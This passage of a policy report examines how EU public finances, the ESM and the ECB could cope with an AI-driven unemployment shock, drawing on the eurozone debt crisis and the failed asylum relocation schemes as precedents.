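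| Greece | 43.3% / 15.6% | +1.38 | −1.77 | surplus of 0.6 |
| Italy | 44.2% / 19.9% | +1.20 | −1.28 | 2.9 |
| Romania | 29.7% / 9.2% | +1.05 | −1.05 | 5.8 |
| Germany | 36.0% / 18.5% | +0.86 | −1.30 | 4.1 |
| Spain | 36.1% / 19.7% | +0.84 | −1.36 | 2.0 |
| Poland | 32.3% / 19.2% | +0.70 | −1.79 | 6.3 |
| France | 39.0% / 27.4% | +0.59 | −1.93 | 5.7 |
| Netherlands | 30.2% / 23.1% | +0.42 | −2.53 | 1.9 |

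France is less vulnerable here than its current deficit suggests, because it already taxes capital fairly heavily. The Netherlands does well whatever happens to services, and it starts with a small deficit. Italy has one of the largest increases and also had one of the weakest positions in the studies of exposed jobs. The Greek result is much less reliable because Greece has many self-employed people. If two-thirds of their income counts as labor income, the country drops from second place to twenty-third.

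Foreign ownership could matter more than any of these national differences. If Europeans keep the capital they have and foreign investors finance everything that automation adds, Europeans would own about 80% of the capital in use. If governments tax only their own residents' capital income, the deficit rises by 2.9 points, and holding public services fixed no longer helps. Profits on the foreign-owned capital go abroad, where European governments can't tax the income or what its owners buy with it.

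If governments tax capital where firms use it, the increase is only 0.8 points when services follow demand and 0.2 when they are fixed. Real tax systems lie in between. A country can tax the profits of a foreign-owned data center on its territory, but it has a much weaker claim on profits from software sold from abroad.

### The cost of unemployment itself

Bastani and colleagues assume full employment in all these scenarios, so everyone who loses a task to a machine finds other work. They acknowledge that their results probably understate the pressure on budgets. Their model therefore estimates how a successful transition to AI might affect public finances, but it leaves out the additional cost of a labor shock.

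If each additional unemployed person costs the state €20,000 a year in benefits and lost revenue, the 2-point reference shock would cost about €90 billion a year (about 0.5% of the EU's 2024 GDP), the 5-point shock about €220 billion (about 1.2%) and the 10-point shock about €440 billion (about 2.4%). The annual cost of the 5-point shock would be larger than the whole EU budget for 2027.

These are annual costs once unemployment has reached its new level. If the 5-point shock built up evenly over three years, governments would pay about €330 billion in that time and another €220 billion each year after that while unemployment stayed high. Spending on unemployment benefits also surged during the pandemic, but it was back to a more normal level by 2021 (Eurofound, 2024).

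Figures from Germany, where benefits are fairly generous, suggest that €20,000 is too low. Germany had about 2.6 million registered unemployed people in 2023, according to IAB's *Zentrale Befunde zu aktuellen Arbeitsmarktthemen 2025* (2025). Dividing the €67.5 billion by that number gives roughly €26,000 each. The same calculation for 2014, with figures from IAB, gives about €19,600. The total rose markedly again in 2024, according to IAB-Forum, the institute's online magazine. At €26,000 a person, the 5-point shock would cost Germany €57 billion a year rather than €44 billion.

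Even €26,000 may understate the cost of an AI shock. Many of Germany's unemployed have been out of work for a long time and would earn modest wages if they found a job. An accountant or programmer who lost a job to AI would probably have paid more tax than these people would if they were working, and would at first qualify for a higher benefit.

Romania is at the other extreme, with 0.2% of its spending on social benefits going to unemployment in 2023, compared with 2.5% in Sweden, according to *Expenditure on social benefits by functions and country (% horizontal). 2023* (2025) from Eustat, the Basque statistics office. These shares can mislead because they also depend on how many people are unemployed, and the European Commission's *Social protection statistics* suggests comparing spending per unemployed person instead. Romania's total spending on social protection was €5,125 per inhabitant,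 adjusted for prices, according to Eustat's *Expenditure on social protection per head of population in the EU-27* (2025). About €10 of that went to unemployment, or very roughly €400 a year for each unemployed person.

The Romanian state would lose mainly tax revenue. If a job there costs the employer €20,000 a year, a labor tax rate of 29.7% yields about €5,900. The state might lose up to €2,100 more in consumption taxes if the household cut its spending by the full amount of lost pay. The total would be between €6,000 and €8,500 per unemployed person, less than half the assumed figure. Households would bear the losses the government avoids, so a Romanian family would have to cover much more of its lost pay than a German family would, from savings, help from relatives or a job abroad.

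For the EU as a whole, €20,000 is more likely to be too low than too high. EU countries spent €4.6 trillion on social benefits in 2023, 3.9% of it on unemployment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spent €4.6 trillion on social protection benefits in 2023*. That is about €180 billion, or nearly €14,000 for each of roughly 13 million unemployed people, not counting lost taxes. Some of the money goes to people on short-time work or in early retirement, so the true average is lower. *Study shows high cost of unemployment in six EU countries* reports an older calculation of between €18,008 and €33,443 a year in six countries, including Germany, France and Spain. That calculation came from an industry group for household services, which had an interest in showing that unemployment is expensive.

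National deficits already leave little room for such costs. The Commission expects the EU's combined deficit to reach 3.6% of GDP in 2027, with 13 countries above the 3% limit. If the 5-point shock added 1.2 points to every country's deficit, 21 of the 27 would exceed the limit. Only Cyprus, Denmark, Greece, Ireland, Luxembourg and Portugal would stay below it.

An uneven shock would divide governments more than an even one. If half of the 11 million job losses fell on Italy, Spain and Greece, and the cost per person varied with national income, those three countries would each pay about 2.4% of GDP a year and the others about 0.8%. Italy's deficit would rise above 5% of GDP. The Dutch deficit would stay under 3%, but Germany's, already forecast at 4.1%, would rise to nearly 5%.

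### When growth would pay for the shock

Adding the cost of unemployment to the model's results gives a rough idea of whether growth could cover it. The table shows the change in the EU's deficit in points of value added. A minus sign means the deficit falls because growth more than covers the cost.

| Growth and spending | No extra unemployment | 2-point shock | 5-point shock | 10-point shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
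| Services and cash benefits grow with the economy | +0.9 | +1.4 | +2.2 | +3.6 |
| Services grow with the economy, cash benefits follow wages | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.7 | +2.1 |
| Services fixed, cash benefits grow with the economy | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Services fixed, no additional capital | −0.3 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| Foreigners own all new capital, governments tax only residents | +2.9 | +3.4 | +4.3 | +5.6 |

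Most of these numbers are probably too optimistic, because they combine the output of a fully employed economy with the cost of mass unemployment. Even so, growth covers the cost of the 5-point shock in only one row, by a small margin, and does not cover the 10-point shock in any row. Governments could improve the result by freezing services and linking benefits to wages, but they would be doing so while millions of people were losing their jobs.

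The fourth row, which holds the capital stock fixed, may be the best guide to the first few years. The other rows assume that firms can get all the capital they want at an unchanged price, and in the benchmark scenario the capital stock grows by about a quarter, which would take time. With no growth in capital, output rises by only 0.6% and wages fall by nearly 10%, because displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks. Bastani and colleagues suggest reading this version as the short run. Office software spreads faster than factory equipment, so some of the growth might arrive within three years, but the job losses could easily come first.

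At a tax rate of 19.6%, capital income in the EU would have to rise by about €1.1 trillion, or 14%, to bring in €220 billion a year. Wage savings would supply about €440 billion of that if the 11 million lost jobs had each cost firms the EU average of about €40,000. The remaining €680 billion would have to come from new output, equal to nearly 4% of GDP, on top of normal growth. With 5% fewer people at work, output per worker would need to grow by about three percentage points a year more than it otherwise would, compared with the OECD's upper estimate of 0.9 points from AI.

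The same calculation for the 2-point shock gives about 1.2 points a year, not far above the OECD's estimate. A small shock could therefore leave budgets no worse off if Europeans owned much of the new capital and governments restrained spending. VAT on the owners' purchases in Europe would help a little.

A large shock is less likely to do so, partly because the weak demand that kept people out of work would also keep tax revenue down. In Fofanah's simulation, AI destroyed the most jobs when customers bought only a little more as prices fell, which gives firms little reason to expand production. If demand were strong enough to produce the missing €680 billion, many of the 11 million would probably find new jobs. Until then, national governments would have to cut spending, raise taxes or borrow, and how much they could borrow would depend on the interest rate investors charged.

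## How the eurozone crisis was contained

Between 2010 and 2015, Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Cyprus lost or nearly lost the ability to borrow from private investors. The other euro countries lent them €295 billion through their rescue funds, according to Confrontations Europe (2026), and the ECB promised to buy government bonds if necessary. All five kept the euro. The episode is Europe's closest precedent for a severe AI labor shock, because it combined mass unemployment, strained budgets and governments that had to decide how far to help one another.

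### From a weak budget to a threatened currency

When a government has to borrow more and investors begin to doubt that it will repay, they demand a higher interest rate. Economists call the difference between that rate and Germany's the spread. A country with its own currency can usually count on its central bank to buy its bonds as a last resort. A euro member has no such guarantee, so an investor who expects others to stop lending has good reason to stop first. The resulting rise in the interest rate makes default more likely, even if the budget was manageable before.

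Banks spread a government's borrowing problems to the rest of the economy. They hold a lot of their own government's debt, and old bonds lose value when new ones pay more. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets, €6 billion of capital and €10 billion of ten-year government bonds that pay 3% a year. If investors start to demand 5%, those bonds lose about 15% of their market value, and the €1.5 billion loss equals a quarter of the bank's capital. The bank may not have to book the loss if it plans to hold the bonds to maturity, but its lenders can still calculate it. The bank lends less to protect its capital. Firms that cannot renew their credit lay off workers, tax revenue falls, and the government has to borrow even more.

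Trouble can also spread from banks to governments. Ireland entered 2008 with low public debt, then guaranteed its banks' liabilities. The cost of rescuing them pushed its 2010 deficit to about 30% of GDP. When Greece wrote down its debt to private investors in 2012, Cypriot banks lost the equivalent of nearly a quarter of Cyprus's GDP, and a year later Cyprus needed a rescue too.

The euro itself is in danger once savers wonder whether their country will keep it. A Greek with €20,000 in an Athens bank would lose much of its value if Greece converted deposits into new drachmas, but could avoid that risk by moving the money to Frankfurt. If enough people do that, Greek banks run out of cash, and Greece may have to issue its own money to reopen them. Savers in the next-weakest country then start to worry too.

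### Rescue loans and the ECB's promise

In May 2010 euro governments agreed to lend Greece €80 billion directly, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) added €30 billion. Days later the governments agreed to set up a temporary fund, the European Financial Stability Facility, which borrowed from investors against its members' guarantees. Its permanent successor, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), opened in October 2012 with its own capital.

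The loans came with conditions. Every few months, officials from the Commission, the ECB and the IMF, known as the troika, checked whether a government had cut spending, raised taxes and changed its labor laws as agreed. The lenders released the next instalment only after this check. Spain's loan was for its banks, and most of the conditions concerned them.

| Country | Loans agreed | Paid out by the two rescue funds | Peak spread | Peak unemployment |
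|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | €110bn (2010), €130bn (2012), €86bn (2015) | €204bn | 27 points | 28% |
| Ireland | €85bn (2010) | €18bn | 10 points | 15–16% |
| Portugal | €78bn (2011) | €26bn | 12 points | 17% |
| Spain | up to €100bn (2012) | €41bn | 5.5 points | 26% |
| Cyprus | €10bn (2013) | €6bn | few bonds traded | 16% |
| Italy | none | none | 5 points | 13% |

These figures are approximate, and the spreads are monthly averages for ten-year bonds. The agreed totals are larger than the payments because they include IMF money and other European loans, and because some countries did not draw the full amount available.

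The loans kept the smaller countries afloat, but by late 2011 investors were also selling Italian and Spanish government bonds. Italy owed about €2 trillion, four times what the ESM would be able to lend. The ECB had made matters worse by raising interest rates in April and July 2011 to fight inflation. It reversed both increases by December.

On July 26, 2012, Mario Draghi, then president of the ECB, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The ECB explained in September that, under a program called Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), it could buy unlimited amounts of a country's bonds with up to three years to run, provided the country had accepted an ESM program. The ECB has never bought a bond under OMT, but once investors knew there would always be a buyer, they had less reason to rush to sell, and Spain's spread more than halved by the end of 2013.

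### Greece's near-exit in 2015

In January 2015 Greek voters elected a government led by Alexis Tsipras, whose left-wing party, Syriza, had promised to end the troika's conditions. As talks with the lenders dragged on for five months, savers withdrew their money, and Greek banks came to depend on nearly €90 billion of emergency central bank credit. In late June Tsipras called a referendum on the lenders' terms. The ECB then refused to raise the limit on the emergency credit, so the government closed the banks for three weeks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. Greece missed a payment to the IMF, and on July 5, 61% of voters rejected the terms.

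A week later euro leaders negotiated through the night. The German finance ministry had circulated a paper suggesting that Greece take a "time-out" from the euro for at least five years. Tsipras accepted conditions at least as strict as those the voters had rejected, in return for up to €86 billion. Greece stayed, so by the formal test the Union held together. But the ECB, whose promise had calmed the crisis in 2012, had brought Greece close to leaving by withholding credit.

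### The dispute over the lesson

Defenders of the rescue say conditional lending preserved the euro while limiting moral hazard, the risk that a government takes less care to avoid a loss because others will share it. The conditions were harsh enough that no government would ask for help lightly, and they gave the German, Dutch and Finnish parliaments a reason to approve the loans. All five borrowers have since returned to the bond market. GlobalCapital's *ESM slashes funding target* reports that Spain repaid part of its loan early. The Commission expects Greece to run a budget surplus in 2027. In The International Economy's *Is France in Trouble?* (2026), a collection of experts' opinions, the journalist Philippe Riès argues that the pressure worked in 2011–2013 and that France deserves the same treatment.

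Others think Europe has been too lenient. Brooks (2026), in *How the ECB Will Help France*, argues that a government could default and keep the euro, just as American states have defaulted and kept the dollar. The prospect of default would restrain spending, but ECB support removes that prospect.

Critics of austerity reply that it caused much of the damage itself. In 2010 the IMF expected Greek unemployment to reach 15% in 2012, but it reached 25%. The economy shrank by 17% between 2009 and 2012, about three times as much as the IMF had forecast, and in 2013 the IMF acknowledged notable failures in the program. European governments also waited two years before making Greece's private creditors accept losses, and by then many of those creditors had been repaid in full and taxpayers in other countries had taken over the risk. The loss of legitimacy is harder to measure, but Greek voters learned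 that a referendum could not change the program's terms.

The evidence favors the critics on delay. Spain had more public debt at the end of 2013 than in July 2012, and about as many people out of work, so an improvement in its finances cannot explain why its spread fell. Fear must have accounted for much of the spread, and the ECB could have acted against that fear earlier. But the conditions the ECB attached to its promise may still have served a purpose, because the German government might not have tolerated the promise without them.

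The conditions attached to rescue loans would need to change for an AI shock. In the 2010s lenders wanted borrowers to lower their production costs, and Greece cut its minimum wage by 22% in 2012 partly for that reason. Lower pay, like devaluation, would do little against competition from software, and it would further reduce revenue from labor taxes. To get their money back, lenders might do better to ask a government to shift taxes from work to capital, or to link pensions to wages.

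### What the ESM could carry today

The eurozone has survived something like the middle reference shock before, judging by unemployment alone. A 5-point rise would return the EU to roughly its 2013 unemployment rate. If half the losses fell on Italy, Spain and Greece, Spanish unemployment would reach about 20%, still below its earlier peak. But Germany, the main guarantor of the rescue, had low and falling unemployment in 2013. An evenly spread shock would put 2.2 million more Germans out of work.

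The ESM has €709.4 billion of capital, according to the European Stability Mechanism's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Governments have paid in only €81.1 billion and promised the rest if the fund needs it. The ESM uses this capital to back its own bonds, which lets it borrow cheaply, and lends the money it raises rather than the capital itself. It can lend up to €500 billion, and had more than €430 billion of that available in early 2026, according to Reuters' *European crisis fund worth over $500 billion could be used for defence*.

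In the uneven version of the 5-point shock, unemployment in Italy, Spain and Greece would cost just under €100 billion a year. The ESM could cover this for about four years, as long as private investors kept refinancing those countries' existing debts. If they stopped, Italy alone, which now owes more than €3 trillion, could exhaust the fund in about a year.

Political opposition could limit ESM lending before the fund ran short of money. Every euro country's finance minister must normally agree to a loan. An emergency procedure lowers the threshold to 85% of votes, but Germany, France and Italy can each still veto a loan. The six EU members outside the euro cannot borrow from the ESM. They include Poland and Romania, which have the two largest forecast deficits for 2027.

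Governments also avoid the ESM because voters associate it with the troika. In 2020 it offered euro members up to €240 billion for health costs with hardly any conditions, and none applied. Its managing director, Pierre Gramegna, told Reuters that it could offer credit lines for defense without demanding strict reforms, partly to remove the stigma. Similar credit lines might suit an AI labor shock, since many borrowers would have done nothing to cause it.

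The link between banks and governments is weaker than it was in 2012. The ECB now supervises the largest banks, and they hold more capital. But deposit insurance is still national, and Italy is the only euro country that has not ratified a reform that would let the ESM lend to the common fund for winding up failing banks, according to Agence Europe's *European Stability Mechanism officially welcomes Bulgaria*. Scope Ratings notes that the Italian lower house voted against the reform in December 2023. If many office workers lost their jobs and could not pay their mortgages, banks would come under strain directly, even before government bonds lost any value. Italy scores badly in the studies of exposed jobs, so its own banks might need the fund's support.

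### When the ECB may buy bonds

OMT still exists, but it is unattractive because it requires an ESM program. In 2022 the ECB added the Transmission Protection Instrument (TPI), which requires no such program. According to the European Central Bank's *The Transmission Protection Instrument* (2022), the bank may buy bonds with one to ten years left to maturity, with no fixed limit, if a country's borrowing costs rise in a disorderly way that "country-specific fundamentals" do not justify. The ECB considers four conditions when deciding whether to buy, and a long AI shock could put a government at risk of failing each of them.

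| Condition | What the ECB checks | How an AI shock could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| EU fiscal rules | The country is not in an excessive deficit procedure, or at least has not failed to act on the Council's recommendations | Many countries could enter the procedure, but would pass if they followed the agreed correction |
| Economic imbalances | The country is not in the procedure for excessive imbalances, or has not failed to take the recommended action | High unemployment and rising debt could lead to a procedure |
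| Sustainable debt | Forecasts by the ECB, the Commission, the ESM and the IMF show a sustainable path | A lasting loss of revenue would worsen the forecasts |
| Sound policies | The government keeps its reform commitments and follows the Commission's budget recommendations | Pressure to protect the unemployed could make it break them |

The ECB considers these conditions when making its decision and can adapt them to circumstances. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, points out that relying on the EU's fiscal rules gives the Commission and the Council more leverage over governments. With 21 countries over the deficit limit, some of that leverage would lie with finance ministers whose own budgets broke the rules.

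The ECB must also end its TPI purchases if it finds that lasting tension comes from a country's fundamentals. This condition is the biggest obstacle to using the TPI in an AI shock. Investors might panic in the first months and drive spreads higher than fundamentals justified, which is the situation the TPI is meant for. But if a country permanently lost part of its tax base, its weaker finances would eventually justify a higher spread.

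Inflation is a further limit. It was about 2.4% and falling when Draghi made his promise. In September 2026, prices in the euro area were 3.8% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *French Bond Premium Over Germany Reaches 167 Basis Points Before ECB Decision* (2026), and Eunews (2026) put the October figure at 4%, twice the ECB's target. War in the Middle East has pushed up energy costs. The ECB raised interest rates by a quarter of a point in June and again in September, the news agency Xinhua reported. In October it held its deposit rate at 2.50% but warned that energy prices could raise inflation and slow growth, according to The Brussels Times' *ECB holds interest rates steady but warns energy costs threaten inflation, growth* (2026).

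A central bank fighting inflation cannot easily create money to buy bonds. The TPI's rules forbid any lasting increase in the ECB's balance sheet, so the ECB would have to offset purchases of one country's bonds by holding fewer assets elsewhere. In *Is France in Trouble?*, the economist Charles Calomiris asks how other members would react if the ECB bought less of their debt to support France. He suspects the ECB might let inflation rise instead.

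An AI shock could ease this conflict. If millions of people lost income and AI made services cheaper, inflation might fall well below the ECB's 2% target. The ECB could then cut rates and buy most members' bonds to raise inflation, as it did from 2015. This would also help those governments. A government with very weak credit might be left out, as Greece was because its bonds did not qualify. The policy would work best if the shock hit most of the eurozone. If the losses fell mainly on three countries, average inflation might hardly move, and the ECB would have no inflation-related reason to buy bonds.

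### France, the hardest case

France's current debt trouble shows how little room a large country may have to borrow if a labor shock arrives, though none of the trouble visibly comes from AI. French public debt reached 119.1% of GDP in mid-2026, according to EconoTimes' *BBH Says French Bond Spread Nears Its 2011 High Estimate* (2026). France's bond spread rose from 0.92 percentage points when the ECB met in September to 1.75 on October 22, close to an estimated peak of 1.9 in 2011. Reuters' *French debt risk premium reaches euro zone sovereign crisis levels* (2026) links the rise to doubts about the public finances and to street protests.

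By December 2 the spread had fallen to 1.3 points, according to *法国10年期国债风险溢价降至130个基点，为两个月来首次* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻. Euronews' *French bonds rally as David Lisnard gains in presidential polls* (2026) links the fall to growing support for a pro-business candidate in the 2027 presidential election. Investors are evidently judging the next government as well as the current budget.

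High interest rates raise a government's costs slowly, because it pays them only on new bonds. Sampognaro (2026), in *Quel est le coût pour les finances publiques du spread de taux*, calculates that France pays an average of 2.10% on its marketable debt, although it had to offer 4.94% on new ten-year bonds in early November. If market conditions stayed as they were then, the spread of 1.63 points would cost France €7.4 billion a year (0.2% of GDP) by the end of 2027 and €13.2 billion a year (0.4%) by the end of 2028.

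France has time, but its longer-term outlook is worse. Tokarski (2026), in *Political Instability Meets Fiscal Limits*, warns that without enough budget cuts or tax rises, debt could exceed 130% of GDP by 2030 and interest could cost 3.5% of GDP a year. Foreign investors hold 56% of the debt and may be quicker to sell than domestic ones. French companies outside finance owe another 155% of GDP, compared with 59% in Italy, according to The International Economy, so higher borrowing costs would hurt employers too. But France's tax system would lose less revenue than most if AI shifted income from wages to profits.

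The ESM is too small to replace private lenders to France. Sampognaro's figures imply that France has about €2.9 trillion of marketable debt, and it has to refinance 15% of that within a year. That is around €440 billion, slightly more than the ESM has left to lend, and France would also have to borrow to cover any new deficit. France is also the fund's second-largest guarantor.

That leaves the ECB, whose president, Christine Lagarde, has put the responsibility on Paris, according to *The ECB Does Not Want to Help France* (2026). In October the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said the turmoil did not yet call for the TPI, as APA's *Frankreich derzeit kein Fall für ein EZB-Notprogramm* (2026) reported. In November the ECB described French spreads as reflecting how investors perceive risk, according to Bentzien's *EZB* (2026). That description makes it harder to call the spreads unjustified.

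Many observers expect the ECB to help anyway if things get bad enough. Brooks has no doubt that it would, and predicts that it would create a new program if the TPI did not fit. According to MNI's *New Fiscal Rules Give Lecornu Budget Leeway*, EU officials conceded in 2025 that they would have little choice but to support France. The economist Willem Buiter is less sure, noting in *Is France in Trouble?* that none of the eurozone's 21 finance ministers can give the ECB orders, whereas a national government can change the law that protects its central bank. If the ECB refused and private investors stopped lending, France would have to default inside the euro, or leave it and convert its debts into a new franc.

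### Could the ECB bridge a lasting loss of revenue?

A simple rule helps here. If a government runs the same deficit every year as a share of GDP, its debt eventually settles at about

debt = deficit ÷ growth

where growth is the yearly growth of GDP including inflation. The euro's original limits fit the rule, since a deficit of 3% and growth of 5% give a debt of 60% of GDP. Sampognaro's estimate for France's growth is about 3.2%. To stop its debt from rising above today's 119%, France would need a deficit of no more than 3.8% of GDP.

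Sampognaro expects France to run a deficit of 5.4% of GDP in 2027 if parliament passes the budget unchanged, so it already has a gap of 1.6% of GDP to close. If the 5-point shock added the EU average of 1.2% of GDP, the gap would grow to 2.8%. Removing the whole French spread would save 0.4% of GDP by the end of 2028, a seventh of the gap. The saving would grow as old bonds matured and could approach 2% of GDP after two decades, but by then the ECB would have been holding down one country's borrowing costs for 20 years. Economists call it fiscal dominance when a central bank puts a government's solvency ahead of controlling inflation.

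Faster growth would do more. With a deficit of 6.6%, French debt would stay near 119% of GDP if the economy grew by about 5.5% a year, including inflation. AI might provide part of that growth, but probably not in the first years, when job losses would be greatest.

The ECB can therefore bridge a temporary loss much better than a permanent one. If the 5-point shock cost France 1.2% of GDP for three years and then faded, it would add about 3.6% of GDP to the debt, plus interest. If the loss lasted 20 years, it would add about 24%. Bond purchases or an ESM loan could still give a government a few calm years to change its taxes and spending, but the country would still owe the money.

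## Why sharing responsibility for asylum seekers failed

The EU tried to compel governments to share responsibility for asylum seekers, whereas in the eurozone crisis each government could decide whether to lend to its neighbors. In 2015 a majority of governments adopted legally binding national quotas for taking in asylum seekers, but most of the places went unfilled.

### What the Dublin rules do

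The Dublin rules, named after a 1990 convention, determine which EU country must examine an asylum claim. Responsibility goes first to a country where the applicant has close family or one that has issued them a visa. Otherwise, as with most people who arrive by boat, it falls to the country where the person entered the EU. Suppose a Syrian lands on the Greek island of Lesbos and travels on to Munich. To send him back, German officials must find a record of his entry, ask Greece to take the case and transfer him, normally within six months of Greece's agreement. If they miss the deadline, Germany must handle the claim.

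The rules concentrate claims in a few places. In 2024 Cyprus and Greece each received more than 7,000 asylum applications per million inhabitants, while Romania received 127 and Slovakia 30, according to the International Rescue Committee (2025). The rules also give arrival states a reason to let people travel on without taking their fingerprints. Even when officials find a fingerprint record, few people go back. Germany asked other members to take 35,942 people in 2025, according to osna.fm's *Germany Delivers Only 5% of Requested Asylum Transfers to Other EU Nations*. They agreed to take 23,912, and Germany transferred 5,377. That is 15% of the requests, not the 5% given in the headline.

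More than a million people crossed the Mediterranean to Europe in 2015, about 850,000 of them to Greece, and most then travelled on. European courts had ruled in 2011 that other countries could not send asylum seekers back to Greece because conditions there were so bad. The Dublin rules had therefore stopped working on the busiest route before the crisis began.

### The 2015 quotas

EU ministers first tried voluntary pledges. In July 2015 they offered places for about 32,000 asylum seekers in Greece and Italy, short of a target of 40,000, and Austria and Hungary offered none, EUobserver reported. As arrivals rose, the Commission proposed moving another 120,000 under a treaty article that allows emergency asylum measures by qualified majority. EU leaders had promised in June to distribute asylum seekers by consensus, but ministers put the proposal to a vote on September 22. Czechia, Hungary,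 Romania and Slovakia voted against it, and Finland abstained. Poland voted in favor, but a month later Polish voters elected a party that rejected the quotas.

The two decisions together covered up to 160,000 people. These included 54,000 to be relocated from Hungary, which was receiving large numbers itself, but the Hungarian government refused to take part even as a beneficiary. Governments were eventually legally committed to taking 98,256 people. A year after the plan began, they had relocated 5,821, and Rettman, an editor at EUobserver, called the plan a farce. The final total was 34,705, with 21,999 from Greece and 12,706 from Italy, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Migration management in Greece and Italy* (2019). Those relocated made up about 22% of asylum seekers in Greece and 4% in Italy, according to the European Data Journalism Network's *EU states fell short on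 sharing refugees, say auditors*.

| Country | Places committed | People taken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | 130 | 170 | over 100% |
| Finland | 2,100 | 2,000 | 95% |
| Sweden | 3,800 | 3,000 | 80% |
| Germany | 27,500 | 10,800 | 39% |
| France | 19,700 | 5,000 | 26% |
| Spain | 9,300 | 1,400 | 15% |
| Slovakia | 900 | 16 | 2% |
| Czechia | 2,700 | 12 | under 1% |
| Poland | 6,200 | 0 | 0% |
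| Hungary | 1,300 | 0 | 0% |

The larger figures are rounded. The four countries at the bottom of the table account for only about a sixth of the missing places, although they attracted most of the attention. Germany, France and Spain, which had all voted for the quotas, account for roughly three-fifths. Germany had a fair excuse, and a better one than France or Spain, because about 890,000 asylum seekers had reached it directly in 2015.

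Reluctance was only part of the problem. The scheme covered only nationalities whose claims usually succeeded, such as Syrians and Eritreans, and many people arriving in Italy came from elsewhere. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the auditors chiefly blamed the Greek and Italian authorities for failing to identify enough candidates. Leo Brincat, who led the audit, estimated that governments could have relocated another 36,000 eligible people from Italy alone.

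### Rulings without relocations

Slovakia and Hungary asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the larger decision, and lost in September 2017. The Court held that the leaders' promise of consensus could not change the voting rule in the treaty. In April 2020 it ruled against Poland, Hungary and Czechia for refusing to carry out the decisions (*Judgment in Joined Cases C-715/17, C-718/17 and C-719/17*, 2020). According to ECRE, a network of refugee organisations, Poland and Czechia had at first offered some places. Slovakia had taken 16 people, and the Commission did not sue it.

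The three governments had argued that the asylum seekers might endanger public security. PILA's *CJEU says Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic violated EU law* (2020) reports that the court rejected this argument because none of them had examined each case. A state may refuse someone if, after examining that person's case, it has specific, objective reasons to think them dangerous.

The Commission's victory had little practical effect because the quotas had expired in September 2017, two and a half years before the ruling. The Court could have imposed fines only if the Commission had brought a second case, which it never did. The three governments therefore paid no fines for disregarding a valid law until it lapsed.

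A fine might not have changed their minds. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, in a separate case about rules that made it almost impossible to apply for asylum there. The total reached about €930 million by June 2026, according to Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel* (2026), and at that rate it would have passed €1.1 billion in early December. The Commission deducts the money from Hungary's EU funds. Viktor Orbán's government let the fines grow for nearly two years rather than change the rules. His successor, Péter Magyar, was still hoping for a deal to end the daily fine, according to Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026).

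### Checks at internal borders

Some of the countries that had supported the quotas also broke with cooperation by bringing back border checks. The Schengen rules abolished routine passport checks between most EU countries, and let governments restore them only temporarily and as a last resort. Germany restored checks at the Austrian border in September 2015. In January 2016 Sweden began to demand identity documents from people arriving from Denmark. Within hours Denmark introduced checks at its border with Germany, because it feared that people who could not enter Sweden would stay in Denmark. Such checks do little to reduce the number of asylum seekers in Europe, but they can leave more of them in a neighboring country, which then has a reason to introduce its own checks.

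Governments renewed these checks for years, often on much the same grounds. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not keep extending them beyond six months without a new threat. Governments then cited new threats and kept renewing the checks. In 2024 the EU amended the Schengen rules to allow checks for up to two years, and longer in exceptional cases, which brought the law closer to what governments were already doing.

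Germany extended its checks to all its land borders that September, and in May 2025 it began to turn away asylum seekers there. A Berlin court found this unlawful in the case of three Somalis, but the interior minister said the policy would continue. In July Poland set up checks on its side of the border, complaining that Germany was pushing migrants back across it. Both countries remained in the Schengen area, and trucks and commuters still crossed, but more slowly.

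### The 2024 pact

Governments next tried a voluntary scheme. Twenty-three countries backed a plan in 2022 to relocate 8,000 people from the Mediterranean states, but by the following February they had moved only 5.4% of that number (Euronews, 2023). Small numbers still made a difference to a small country such as Cyprus, which Politis' *Cyprus Completes Relocation of 3,039 Asylum Seekers Under EU Scheme* describes as the largest beneficiary among five Mediterranean states.

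The EU then adopted the Pact on Migration and Asylum in 2024, which keeps the first-arrival principle. The Jacques Delors Institute (2026) describes a bargain in which arrival states have to run stricter border procedures and get compulsory help every year in return. But no government has to accept people. It can instead pay €20,000 for each person it does not take, as Dawn reports, or provide staff and equipment. Each country's share of the help depends on its population and GDP. The law sets a yearly minimum of 30,000 relocations, or €600 million.

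Governments began to shrink the first pool before the pact applied. In December 2025 they cut it to 21,000 relocations or €420 million, arguing that the rules would cover only half of 2026, according to Genovese (2025), in *EU reduces asylum seeker relocations from countries under migratory pressure*. That total still included the shares of Spain, Italy, Greece and Cyprus, which were to receive help and did not have to deliver their own contributions. It counted €42 million that Spain did not have to provide, for example, according to Genovese (2026), in *How EU countries watered down 'solidarity' plans to relocate asylum seekers*. The Council's lawyers also thought that governments could go below the legal minimum because, under the law, the pool should reflect needs.

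Home affairs ministers settled the second pool on December 3, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Pact on migration and asylum* (2026). The table's figures for 2026 come from Genovese and leave out contributions that existed only on paper. Its figures for 2027 come from Német's *Közel tízmillió euró értékű segítséget ajánlott fel Magyarország az EU migrációs alapjába* (2026).

| | 2026 (from June) | 2027 |
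|---|---|---|
| Reference level | 21,000 people or €420m | 30,000 people or €600m |
| Relocations pledged | 8,878 | 10,732 |
| Money pledged | €76m | €139m |
| Hungary | nothing | €10.0m in other support |
| Slovakia | nothing | €5.9m in other support |

Valued at €20,000 a person, the pledges in both years are worth about three-fifths of the reference level. Germany and France offered nine-tenths of the relocations for 2027. Austria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia and Poland owe nothing that year because of migration they have already absorbed, and Bulgaria will take 10 people, according to The Brussels Times' *EU to finalise migration solidarity pool as six nations seek exemptions* (2026).

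Euronews' *EU to relocate just 1,283 asylum seekers in 2026* (2026) puts physical relocations at about a seventh of the pledges. Governments can meet the rest through offsets. For example, if Germany agrees to handle the claim of someone who should have applied in Greece, it can count that person as relocated. Greece avoids possibly having to take the person back, but Germany carried out so few returns in 2025 that most of these people would probably have stayed in Germany anyway.

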